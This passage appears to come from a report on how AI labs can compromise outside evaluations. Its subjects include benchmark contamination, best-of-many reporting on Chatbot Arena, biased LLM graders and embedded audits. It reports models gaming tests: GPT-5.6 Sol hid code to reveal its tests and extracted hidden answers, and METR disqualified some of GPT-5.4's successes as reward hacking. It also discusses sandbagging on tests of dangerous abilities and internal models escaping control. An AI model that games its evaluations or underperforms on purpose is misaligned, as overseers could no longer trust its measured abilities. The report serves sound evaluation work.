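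Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only before the o3 launch. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch told some of them, without naming the company. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called this a mistake and said that Epoch should have refused any deal that kept its contributors uninformed.

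What OpenAI did with the problems is harder to establish. Besiroglu said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Outsiders can't check either assurance. Commenters also pointed out that even if a lab keeps a promise not to train on the problems, it can still run many versions of a model on them and keep whichever changes raise the score.

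Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on a holdout. Epoch was still writing that holdout, although Besiroglu's comment had given the impression that it already existed.

When Epoch tested the public release of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent, below OpenAI's headline figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI had used a version with more computing power for its headline figure, and its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch used a different setup and a newer release of the benchmark. The token budget alone can change a FrontierMath score substantially, so the gap is weak evidence of contamination.

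The economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would own and read even the holdout questions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection is a good one, because a lab that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the solutions makes cheating more expensive and harder to do by accident, but doesn't rule it out.

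Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsorship publicly. It has since stated what OpenAI can see when reporting FrontierMath results. Epoch also adopted a stricter holdout for Tier 4, a set of research-level problems it added later with more money from OpenAI. Epoch withheld both the questions and solutions for 20 of the 48 unpublished problems from OpenAI.

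Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division as it stood in early 2026, before the corrections, together with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| Score on the holdout | 42% | 55% |

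The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, 12 of them public. In November 2026, Epoch AI still listed OpenAI as the funder and as the only company with access to part of the set. Despite OpenAI's access, a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, led both parts when the corrected version came out, with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4.

### How a holdout detects contamination

Suppose an evaluator writes 300 questions, holds out 50 at random and gives the lab the other 250. Random selection should make the two sets about equally hard, so a model that has not benefited from the lab's access to the 250 questions should get similar scores on both.

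Now suppose the model solves 175 of the 250 visible questions (70 per cent) and 25 of the 50 in the holdout (50 per cent). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 250 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 points. The gap of 20 points is 2.6 times as large, and luck alone would produce a gap that size less than once in a hundred tests. The evaluator should report 50 per cent as the model's score. At that rate the model would have solved about 125 of the visible questions, so some 50 of its correct answers probably came from exposure.

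A small holdout misses smaller effects. If the gap in this example were 10 points, the evaluator couldn't tell it from luck. An evaluator would need about 390 questions in each part to detect a 10-point inflation four times out of five, with scores near 50 per cent. Together, the two parts would have about 780 questions, more than twice as many as FrontierMath.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems where OpenAI had the solutions, as would be expected if there were contamination. But the holdout has only 53 problems, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to 25 points. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier test also gave no sign of contamination. Five of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs came from the holdout, according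 to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. These results make massive contamination unlikely, but they can't exclude a modest amount.

Including models from other labs could make the comparison more informative. Anthropic and Google have no access to OpenAI's part of FrontierMath. If their models also scored 10 points higher on it, the gap would mean that those problems are easier, but if only OpenAI's models did, exposure to the problems would be the likelier cause.

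A lab that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could train its model to fail the questions the lab had seen. The model would then do worse on those questions than on the holdout, so the same comparison could expose this too.

A holdout can reveal that a model learned particular questions, but not that it practised on thousands of similar ones, because such a model would do well on both the held-out questions and the rest. A holdout is also fully secret only until its first use, because when an evaluator tests a closed model, the questions pass through the lab's computers and the evaluator has to trust the lab not to keep them.

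### Picking the best of many results

A lab that can take a test repeatedly and publish only its best result can inflate its score without seeing the questions. The most detailed evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a request, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the AI models using the Bradley–Terry model, in which each AI model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* and is assumed to beat model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). The published score is a rescaled logarithm of that strength.

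*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records were public. To find unreleased models, the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site and worked out which company was behind each anonymous entry. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

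"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10. Meta had tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

Suppose that a company tests 27 equally good variants and that each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one variant's score is less than *z* standard errors above its true value, the chance that this holds for all 27 is Φ(*z*)²⁷. Under this distribution, the highest score is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so a company that publishes only its best variant can expect to gain about 20 points from noise alone. The expected gain is about 15 points with 10 variants and nearly 6 with 2.

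A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new entry, because the site lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, and 1,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about 11 points. A model with a 20-point advantage wins about 53 per cent of contests. That is a small advantage, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Their simulations are less convincing, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

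The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena also noted that the error ranges of the two identical entries overlap, so their scores differ only by chance. Both points are correct, but the second doesn't help LMArena much, because a company that picks its best score is exploiting such chance differences.

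LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This fits the calculation above, since more votes make each score less noisy. LMArena added that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It does shrink, but slowly if old votes still count. In that case, a score that is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes will still be about 7 points too high after another 2,000.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine variants. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main issue. He argued that the site encourages vendors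 to game it if they can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers.

Llama 4 also showed that the winning variant may not be the model released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025), and then added the public version separately.

Private testing also gives companies data. A company that runs its model through its own API sees every request the site sends to it, and each extra variant brings in more requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 per cent and fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent. The disagreement is mostly about which models to count as open, because the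 paper's two open categories add up to 38.6 per cent.

This data is useful because users repeat requests. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests from the site, with an AI model as judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against a Llama model, the copy with 30 per cent Arena data won 42.7 per cent, and the copy with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly.

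LMArena replied, fairly, that ArenaHard isn't the live leaderboard and involves no human votes, so the experiment can't show how many Arena points a company would gain. But it does show that access to the stream of questions is enough for a model to improve a lot on one kind of test without improving in general, even when no single question is secret.

The site, now called Arena, has changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, scores from private tests stay "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. Retired models appear on a public list, and a company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Companies may still test many variants privately, and Arena still gives them conversations from those tests. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to limit the number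 of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

An auditor faces the same problem if a lab can run the auditor's test on many versions of a model before choosing one to present. A lab claiming that its model is safe would want the lowest score, and the lowest-scoring of 27 equally dangerous versions would look about two standard errors safer than it is. The auditor can prevent this by recording every version the lab tested, or by testing the chosen version again on new questions.

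### When a lab owns part of the test maker

Scale AI runs more than 20 benchmarks and argues for keeping many of its questions private. It lists contamination among the main problems its leaderboards are meant to solve. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune*. Wang now leads Meta's AI work. He also kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale on the deal.

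Scale says Meta gets no special treatment. Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no preferential access to anything. Neither statement specifically mentions test questions, though Droege's would cover them.

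In October 2026, Meta's Muse models led five of the leaderboards displayed by Scale Labs, Scale's research arm. They took all three top places in finance, law and crisis support. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led most of the others, including those for programming and visual reasoning.

This pattern doesn't show that Scale favoured Meta or leaked anything to it. Meta's models may simply be good at these tasks. Meta may also have bought training data from Scale that resembled the tests, because Scale was recruiting experts for both. That would raise Meta's scores without anyone breaking a rule. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations while the questions are private, which is the main problem with the ownership tie. An independent group could make progress by writing new questions to the same specification and checking whether Meta's lead persists.

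Under Scale's rule against repeated exposure, a model can appear on a leaderboard only the first time its developer encounters the questions. But several leaderboards list successive models from the same developers, including Anthropic and Meta. The rule may apply only to some tests, or Scale may replace the questions between models.

Before releasing Muse Spark, Meta also tested its safety with PropensityBench, which researchers at the University of Maryland developed with Scale, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. The university led the project, but Meta held nearly half of Scale's shares at the time. Readers who see PropensityBench described only as a university framework would not know about Meta's connection to it.

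Ownership can also change after an evaluator has won a trusted role. Before Meta's investment, Scale AI agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Developers could take the tests at Scale and choose whether to share their results with the government. A government that relies on a private test maker could require it to report any change of ownership and have someone else recheck the questions afterwards. The government could also keep the questions itself, as NIST does with its blind datasets.

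### When the audited lab supplies the questions

UK AISI had good reasons to use OpenAI's list of malicious requests when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. A lab decides which requests its model should refuse, and many hacking requests can serve either legitimate or criminal purposes. With a list from the lab, the evaluator doesn't have to argue afterwards about whether an answer broke the rules.

The lab can also choose requests that its safeguards handle well, even without meaning to. Its staff have probably used similar requests to develop the safeguards, which would then work better on the lab's list than on an outsider's.

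How much OpenAI's selection of the questions matters depends on the result. Because UK AISI did find a jailbreak, the choice of questions gives no reason to doubt the finding. If the list was too easy, the safeguards are even weaker than the test suggests. If UK AISI had found nothing, the result would have supported only the claim that the safeguards held for requests OpenAI had selected.

An evaluator can test for this by adding its own requests. Suppose it uses 100 of the lab's requests and writes another 100 from the same description of forbidden behaviour, without showing them to the lab. If the model complies with 2 of the lab's requests and 15 of the evaluator's, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator should first check that its own requests are forbidden, ideally by asking an outside expert who doesn't know which list each request came from. If they are, 15% is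 the better estimate of how often the safeguards would fail against an attacker, who won't be working from the lab's list.

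## The grader: when a model scores the answers

Evaluators who compare a model's answers to the lab's requests with its answers to their own requests have to decide whether each answer broke the rules. People can grade 200 answers, but larger tests produce thousands of transcripts, so the grader is often another AI model. If the audited lab owns the grader, it controls a tool that can change the result even when the tested model behaves the same.

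### From transcript to score

A grader is usually an ordinary language model with special instructions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes the prompts used in the study. In the simplest one, the grader receives a conversation and one item from a rubric (a written marking scheme). It must return "true" if the last answer meets every part of the item and "false" otherwise. A program then adds up the verdicts. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, has 48,562 such items, each with a weight that the grader doesn't see. Some items are negative, so an answer that meets them loses points.

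A grader can also give a whole answer a mark on a scale, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Comparisons are sensitive to order. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that graders from four model families picked a different winner in 55.4 per cent of cases when the two answers were swapped. Evaluators can run both orders and record a tie when the results conflict, but this throws away much of the data.

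### How grading errors change the reported rate

Suppose a test measures how often a model misbehaves. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real misbehaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable behaviour that it correctly passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how these two numbers affect a score. For misbehaviour, the relation is:

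observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The formula adds the misbehaviour that the grader catches to its false alarms. Now suppose two models both misbehave in 10 per cent of cases, and the grader's specificity is 98 per cent for both. It catches 50 per cent of the failures of the model from its own family and 80 per cent of the other model's. The reported rates are:

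- Same family: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 6.8 per cent
- Other family: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.8 per cent

The model related to the grader appears to misbehave almost a third less often than the other model, although their true rates are the same. Grading more transcripts would make the figures more precise without correcting the error. The grader's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the grader would be right about 93 per cent of the time for the related model and 96 per cent for the other.

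### Do graders favour their own family?

To measure favouritism, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Pombal and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems. The same models then acted as graders and judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Running the programs showed which tests they actually passed. The researchers calculated how often each grader wrongly passed its own failures and divided this by how often it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

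They also used HealthBench, which has no certain answers, and compared each grader's scores with a majority vote of five large models. The table gives results for some of the graders:

| Grader | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Points added to its own HealthBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
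| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | −1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 1.5 | 10.9 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader on LiveCodeBench and also the most lenient with its own mistakes. Because it made few errors overall, a ratio of 20 may amount to only a few points in a final score. Its failures may also be harder to spot because it is a strong programmer. When the researchers grouped the answers by how hard they were to grade, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest group, so difficulty explains some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

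A model that misunderstands a problem may well misunderstand it again when grading, so part of this could be a shared blind spot, though an audit would suffer either way. In the worked example, the grader misses 50 per cent of its relative's failures and 20 per cent of the other model's, a ratio of 2.5, which is within the range that Pombal and colleagues measured on programming. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was only 1.5, and chance could explain the difference from 1.

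Another difficulty is that a grader may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. To address this, Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, all older models with public weights. Qwen gave the best answers and Yi the worst, so comparing how each grader treated its own family and other families suggested a large bias for Qwen (16 points) and none for Yi. They then compared how different graders treated the same family's answers. By this measure, Qwen and Yi each gave their own family 7.6 extra points of support, Llama gave 3.4 and Gemma 8.4.

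The most likely explanation for the family effect is familiarity. Each word fragment in an answer from the grader's own family was about twice as predictable to the grader as a fragment in an answer from another family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the estimated family effect fell by 61 per cent.

Not every model has this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in older Claude models, and the opposite in Llama 3 8B, which rated its own answers lower. Newer tests also found little or no bias in some models. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 favoured these transcripts to some extent, but the effect in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was below 0.2 points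 out of 10. *The Quiet Bundling* randomly attributed 25 pieces of code to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody, and found that Claude and Codex didn't favour code credited to their own company.

These two tests changed only the stated author, so they can't detect a preference for a familiar style, which the work on predictability points to. Hiding the author's name from the grader is sensible, but it won't remove that preference.

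### When the grader helped to train the model

A grader can also favour another company's model if that model was trained on data from the grader's own model family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other.

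The researchers compared a copy's win rate when its own teacher was the judge with its average win rate across two judges. For copies of Mistral 7B taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the win rate with the teacher as judge was 23.6 per cent higher than the average. If the average were 50 per cent, a copy would win about 62 per cent of the time with its teacher as judge and 38 per cent with the other judge. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so it depends heavily on which two models are paired.

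The increase was 8.9 per cent when the judge was closely related to the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8 per cent when it was from an older series. It was 5.2 per cent when the teachers only labelled which of two answers was better. Labels alone may pass on some of a grader's preferences, though much less than full answers do.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' writing, but a small program trained to identify the teacher was right 82 per cent of the time. Rewriting the answers in a different style cut the effect between GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Style probably accounts for much of the preference, and an auditor can't rule out this bias by asking the grader whether it recognises the text.

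Labs rarely disclose all their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a grader helped produce or label the data used to train the tested model. An auditor should ask the lab which models did, and avoid using them as graders.

### Recovering the true rate

People can measure a grader's errors by labelling a random sample of transcripts. In the worked example, suppose they read 1,000 transcripts from each model and find 100 cases of misbehaviour in each set. The grader flagged 50 of the 100 from its own family and 80 of the 100 from the other. It also wrongly flagged 18 of the 900 acceptable transcripts in each set. The earlier formula can be rearranged to give a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

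true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- Same family: (0.068 − 0.02) / 0.48 = 10 per cent
- Other family: (0.098 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 10 per cent

This removes the false difference, but it isn't always worth doing. Using the 1,000 human labels alone, the first model's rate is 10 per cent, give or take 1.9 points. The corrected figure has a margin of about 2.7 points, even if the grader scores an unlimited number of other transcripts, because dividing by 0.48 magnifies sampling error. The correction works better with a better grader. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity, about 200 labels are enough for a range less than 10 points wide.

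Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels, but it starts from the human result on the sample and adjusts it for the difference between the grader's rates on the sample and on the full test. In the example, this would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points.

Measuring the grader's errors once and applying the result to every model can widen a false gap between models. In the example, pooling the two models gives a sensitivity of 65 per cent. Correcting with that figure would give rates of 7.6 and 12.4 per cent, and the false gap would grow from 3 points to almost 5.

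Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two graders marking biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were both much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma. When the scores were corrected using the same error rates for both models, the comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Family preference can't fully explain the difference in grading accuracy, because one of the graders, Mistral Large, is related to neither model. Evaluators therefore need human labels for each model they compare, even when the grader is unrelated to those models.

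The same problem can affect a single model in different situations. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked models about invented films, cities and scientists, then either asked them to reconsider or pressed them. The automatic scorer's overall F1 score was 0.916, where 1 is perfect. But its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 per cent across six kinds of prompt, although the samples were small enough that chance could explain the spread. The scorer's results suggested that one kind of pressure increased made-up claims by 9.3 points. With a second AI rater, the estimated increase was only 2.3 points, and the true effect could be zero. Crayton had no human labels, so the study measures disagreement between AI graders.

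A corrected estimate is also imprecise when few answers are labelled. With 48 labelled answers per kind of prompt, Crayton's corrected estimate for another comparison was 3 points, but the true value could have been anywhere from −15 to 20.

### What else the grader's owner controls

A lab can update or compress the grader without notice, just as it can the tested model. If this happens between two audits, a model can seem safer only because the grader now misses more failures. An evaluator can detect large changes by keeping a fixed set of human-labelled transcripts and having the grader mark them before and after each audit. If the grader once caught 80 of 100 known failures and now catches 60, the old and new scores aren't comparable.

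The owner can also withdraw the model. Gemini 1.5 became unavailable during Li and colleagues' study, and they had to use Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment. Keeping the logs lets others check the old verdicts, but nobody can use the old grader to score new answers.

Using the lab's grader also sends the marking scheme through the lab's computers. The lab already receives the questions when the evaluator tests its model, but the grader's prompt may add the answer key and the exact boundary between a pass and a fail. If the audit covers several companies, the lab may also receive answers from its rivals' models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR tests open-source models on its private tasks only through providers that support zero data retention, meaning they don't store the traffic. An evaluator should ask the same of a grader's provider.

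### Deciding which successes count

METR scores most of its tasks automatically, so it uses language models to help check runs rather than score them. It runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the final scores.

The initial estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, METR's human reviewers found that some of the successes behind that estimate came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

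With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR couldn't settle on a reliable figure at all. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reported three results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% range |
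|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Because the independent measurement was unreliable, METR relied more on evidence from the lab.

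The right rule for scoring runs in which a model cheated depends on the lab's claim. Counting cheating as success helps a lab advertise its model's ability, while counting it as failure helps a lab claim that the model can't complete long tasks, even though a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work honestly. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can pick the one that supports the conclusion they want. The evaluator should therefore write the rule before testing, keep the final decision on individual runs, and publish the score under each reasonable rule. OpenAI also wants reports to show which successes the evaluator disqualified, why, and how much this changed the result.

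If people review only flagged runs, any unflagged cheating still counts as success. An evaluator can estimate how much was missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged successful runs. If people read 60 and find no cheating, the rate among all the unflagged successes is probably below 5 per cent.

### The international guidance

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that covers AI graders. It asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, because automation can push them towards things that are easy to score and away from what they want to measure. If they do automate, they should:

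- compare the grader's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample, and check the grader for bias
- consider using several graders or rubrics, measuring how often they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference
- weigh an AI grader against a program with fixed rules, which may suit simpler answers

- check AI tools that search transcripts for cheating against human labels too

This is good advice, but evaluators could follow it and still make the error in the worked example. The guidance doesn't specify a size for the human sample or recommend separate samples from each model. It recommends using the same grader for every model in a comparison, which keeps the marking scheme constant, but a grader that gives higher scores to models from its own family would still skew the results. The guidance also doesn't recommend avoiding graders from the audited lab.

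*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also leaves out much of safety testing. Its exclusions include attacks on safeguards, tests of agents on long tasks, tests of a model's tendencies, and how to interpret results. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI expects the network's next guidance to pay particular attention to agents.

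### Public graders, mixed panels and human checks

An evaluator can depend much less on a lab by using a grader whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. The evaluator can keep an exact copy and run it on its own computers, so no lab can update or withdraw the grader or see the transcripts. Others can also repeat the grading.

Public weights don't make a grader neutral. The four model families in Awuni and colleagues' study all had public weights, and models from all four favoured their own family. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120B, but an auditor who used it to grade OpenAI's models would still be using a grader from the same family. Many public models are also weaker graders, as the LiveCodeBench results show. And a lab can download a public grader and train its model to score well with it.

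Using several graders from different makers reduces the influence of any one model family. When Pombal and colleagues combined five graders by majority vote on IFEval, accuracy stayed the same or rose, and self-preference fell but didn't disappear. The quality of the graders contributed more to the improvement than their variety did. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the choice of panel members changed 18.5 per cent of outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. An auditor should leave the audited lab's models off the panel and, when comparing several labs, should ideally use graders related to none of them.

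Disagreement between graders can also reveal an unclear standard. Anthropic used Claude to grade political even-handedness and checked 250 prompts with GPT-5. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A majority vote would have hidden this difference in interpretation. The comparison was imperfect because Anthropic could use Claude's internal probabilities for each verdict, but OpenAI didn't provide them for GPT-5.

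Human checks are the only one of these methods that doesn't rely on another model's judgment, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three annotators for poor quality, and the other two agreed on only 66.5 per cent of 400 comparisons. They were choosing the better of two answers, which is probably harder than deciding whether a model broke a clear rule. Checking answers about dangerous biology or hacking also requires experts, who are scarce.

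How the evaluator picks transcripts for human review matters as much as how many it picks. Suppose the grader in the worked example scores 2,000 transcripts from its own family's model. It flags 136, of which 100 are real failures and 36 are false alarms. If people check only the flagged transcripts, they will remove the false alarms but report a rate of 5 per cent, which is further from the truth than the grader's own 6.8 per cent. If they also read a random 300 of the 1,864 unflagged transcripts, they can expect to find about 16 failures. That implies about 100 missed failures in total and brings the estimate back to 10 per cent.

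## Auditing inside the lab, with its data, computers and publication terms

A second harness, secret questions and a human-checked grader help an evaluator test a finished model, but they can't show what the model did during training or what it does when the lab's own staff use it. In 2026 several outside evaluators moved staff into the labs to find out. OpenAI calls these staff embedded assessors. They see far more than an evaluator who works through an API, but nearly everything they see belongs to the lab, and the lab can stop them from publishing some of it.

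### Why evaluators moved inside

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what they miss. A lab often uses a new model internally long before releasing it, and a model whose goals differ from its developers' could use that time to run unauthorised copies of itself or sabotage its successor. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

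In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. The research organisation GovAI proposed terms for this access in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising serious concerns. They should cover at least how the lab monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the promise may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if the labs ignore their findings when making decisions.

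METR had already tried a shorter exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a single month and assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies could operate outside the companies' control. METR said that, except where noted, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions. But METR could only do this work because the companies agreed to take part.

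An evaluator can avoid this dependence when a model's weights are public. METR lists its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, while those of OpenAI and Anthropic models were partnerships. Evaluators have no similar way to reach a lab's training records or staff without the lab. An embedded assessor relies on the lab for measurements, logs and often computers, and for permission to examine them.

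### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed embedded assessment so far concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because a lab whose models improve faster has less time to test each one and fix its safeguards.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and did the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and saw figures on training compute, staffing and AI use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. As in its other risk assessments, METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development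 amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR had restricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely largely on scores that Anthropic had recorded, and had limited means of producing its own.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

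METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

One reason to take the finding seriously is that METR had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It is less clear which finding would have served Anthropic's interests. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress could attract investors, but it could also trigger obligations under Anthropic's safety policy and strengthen calls for regulation.

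### A measure that belongs to the lab

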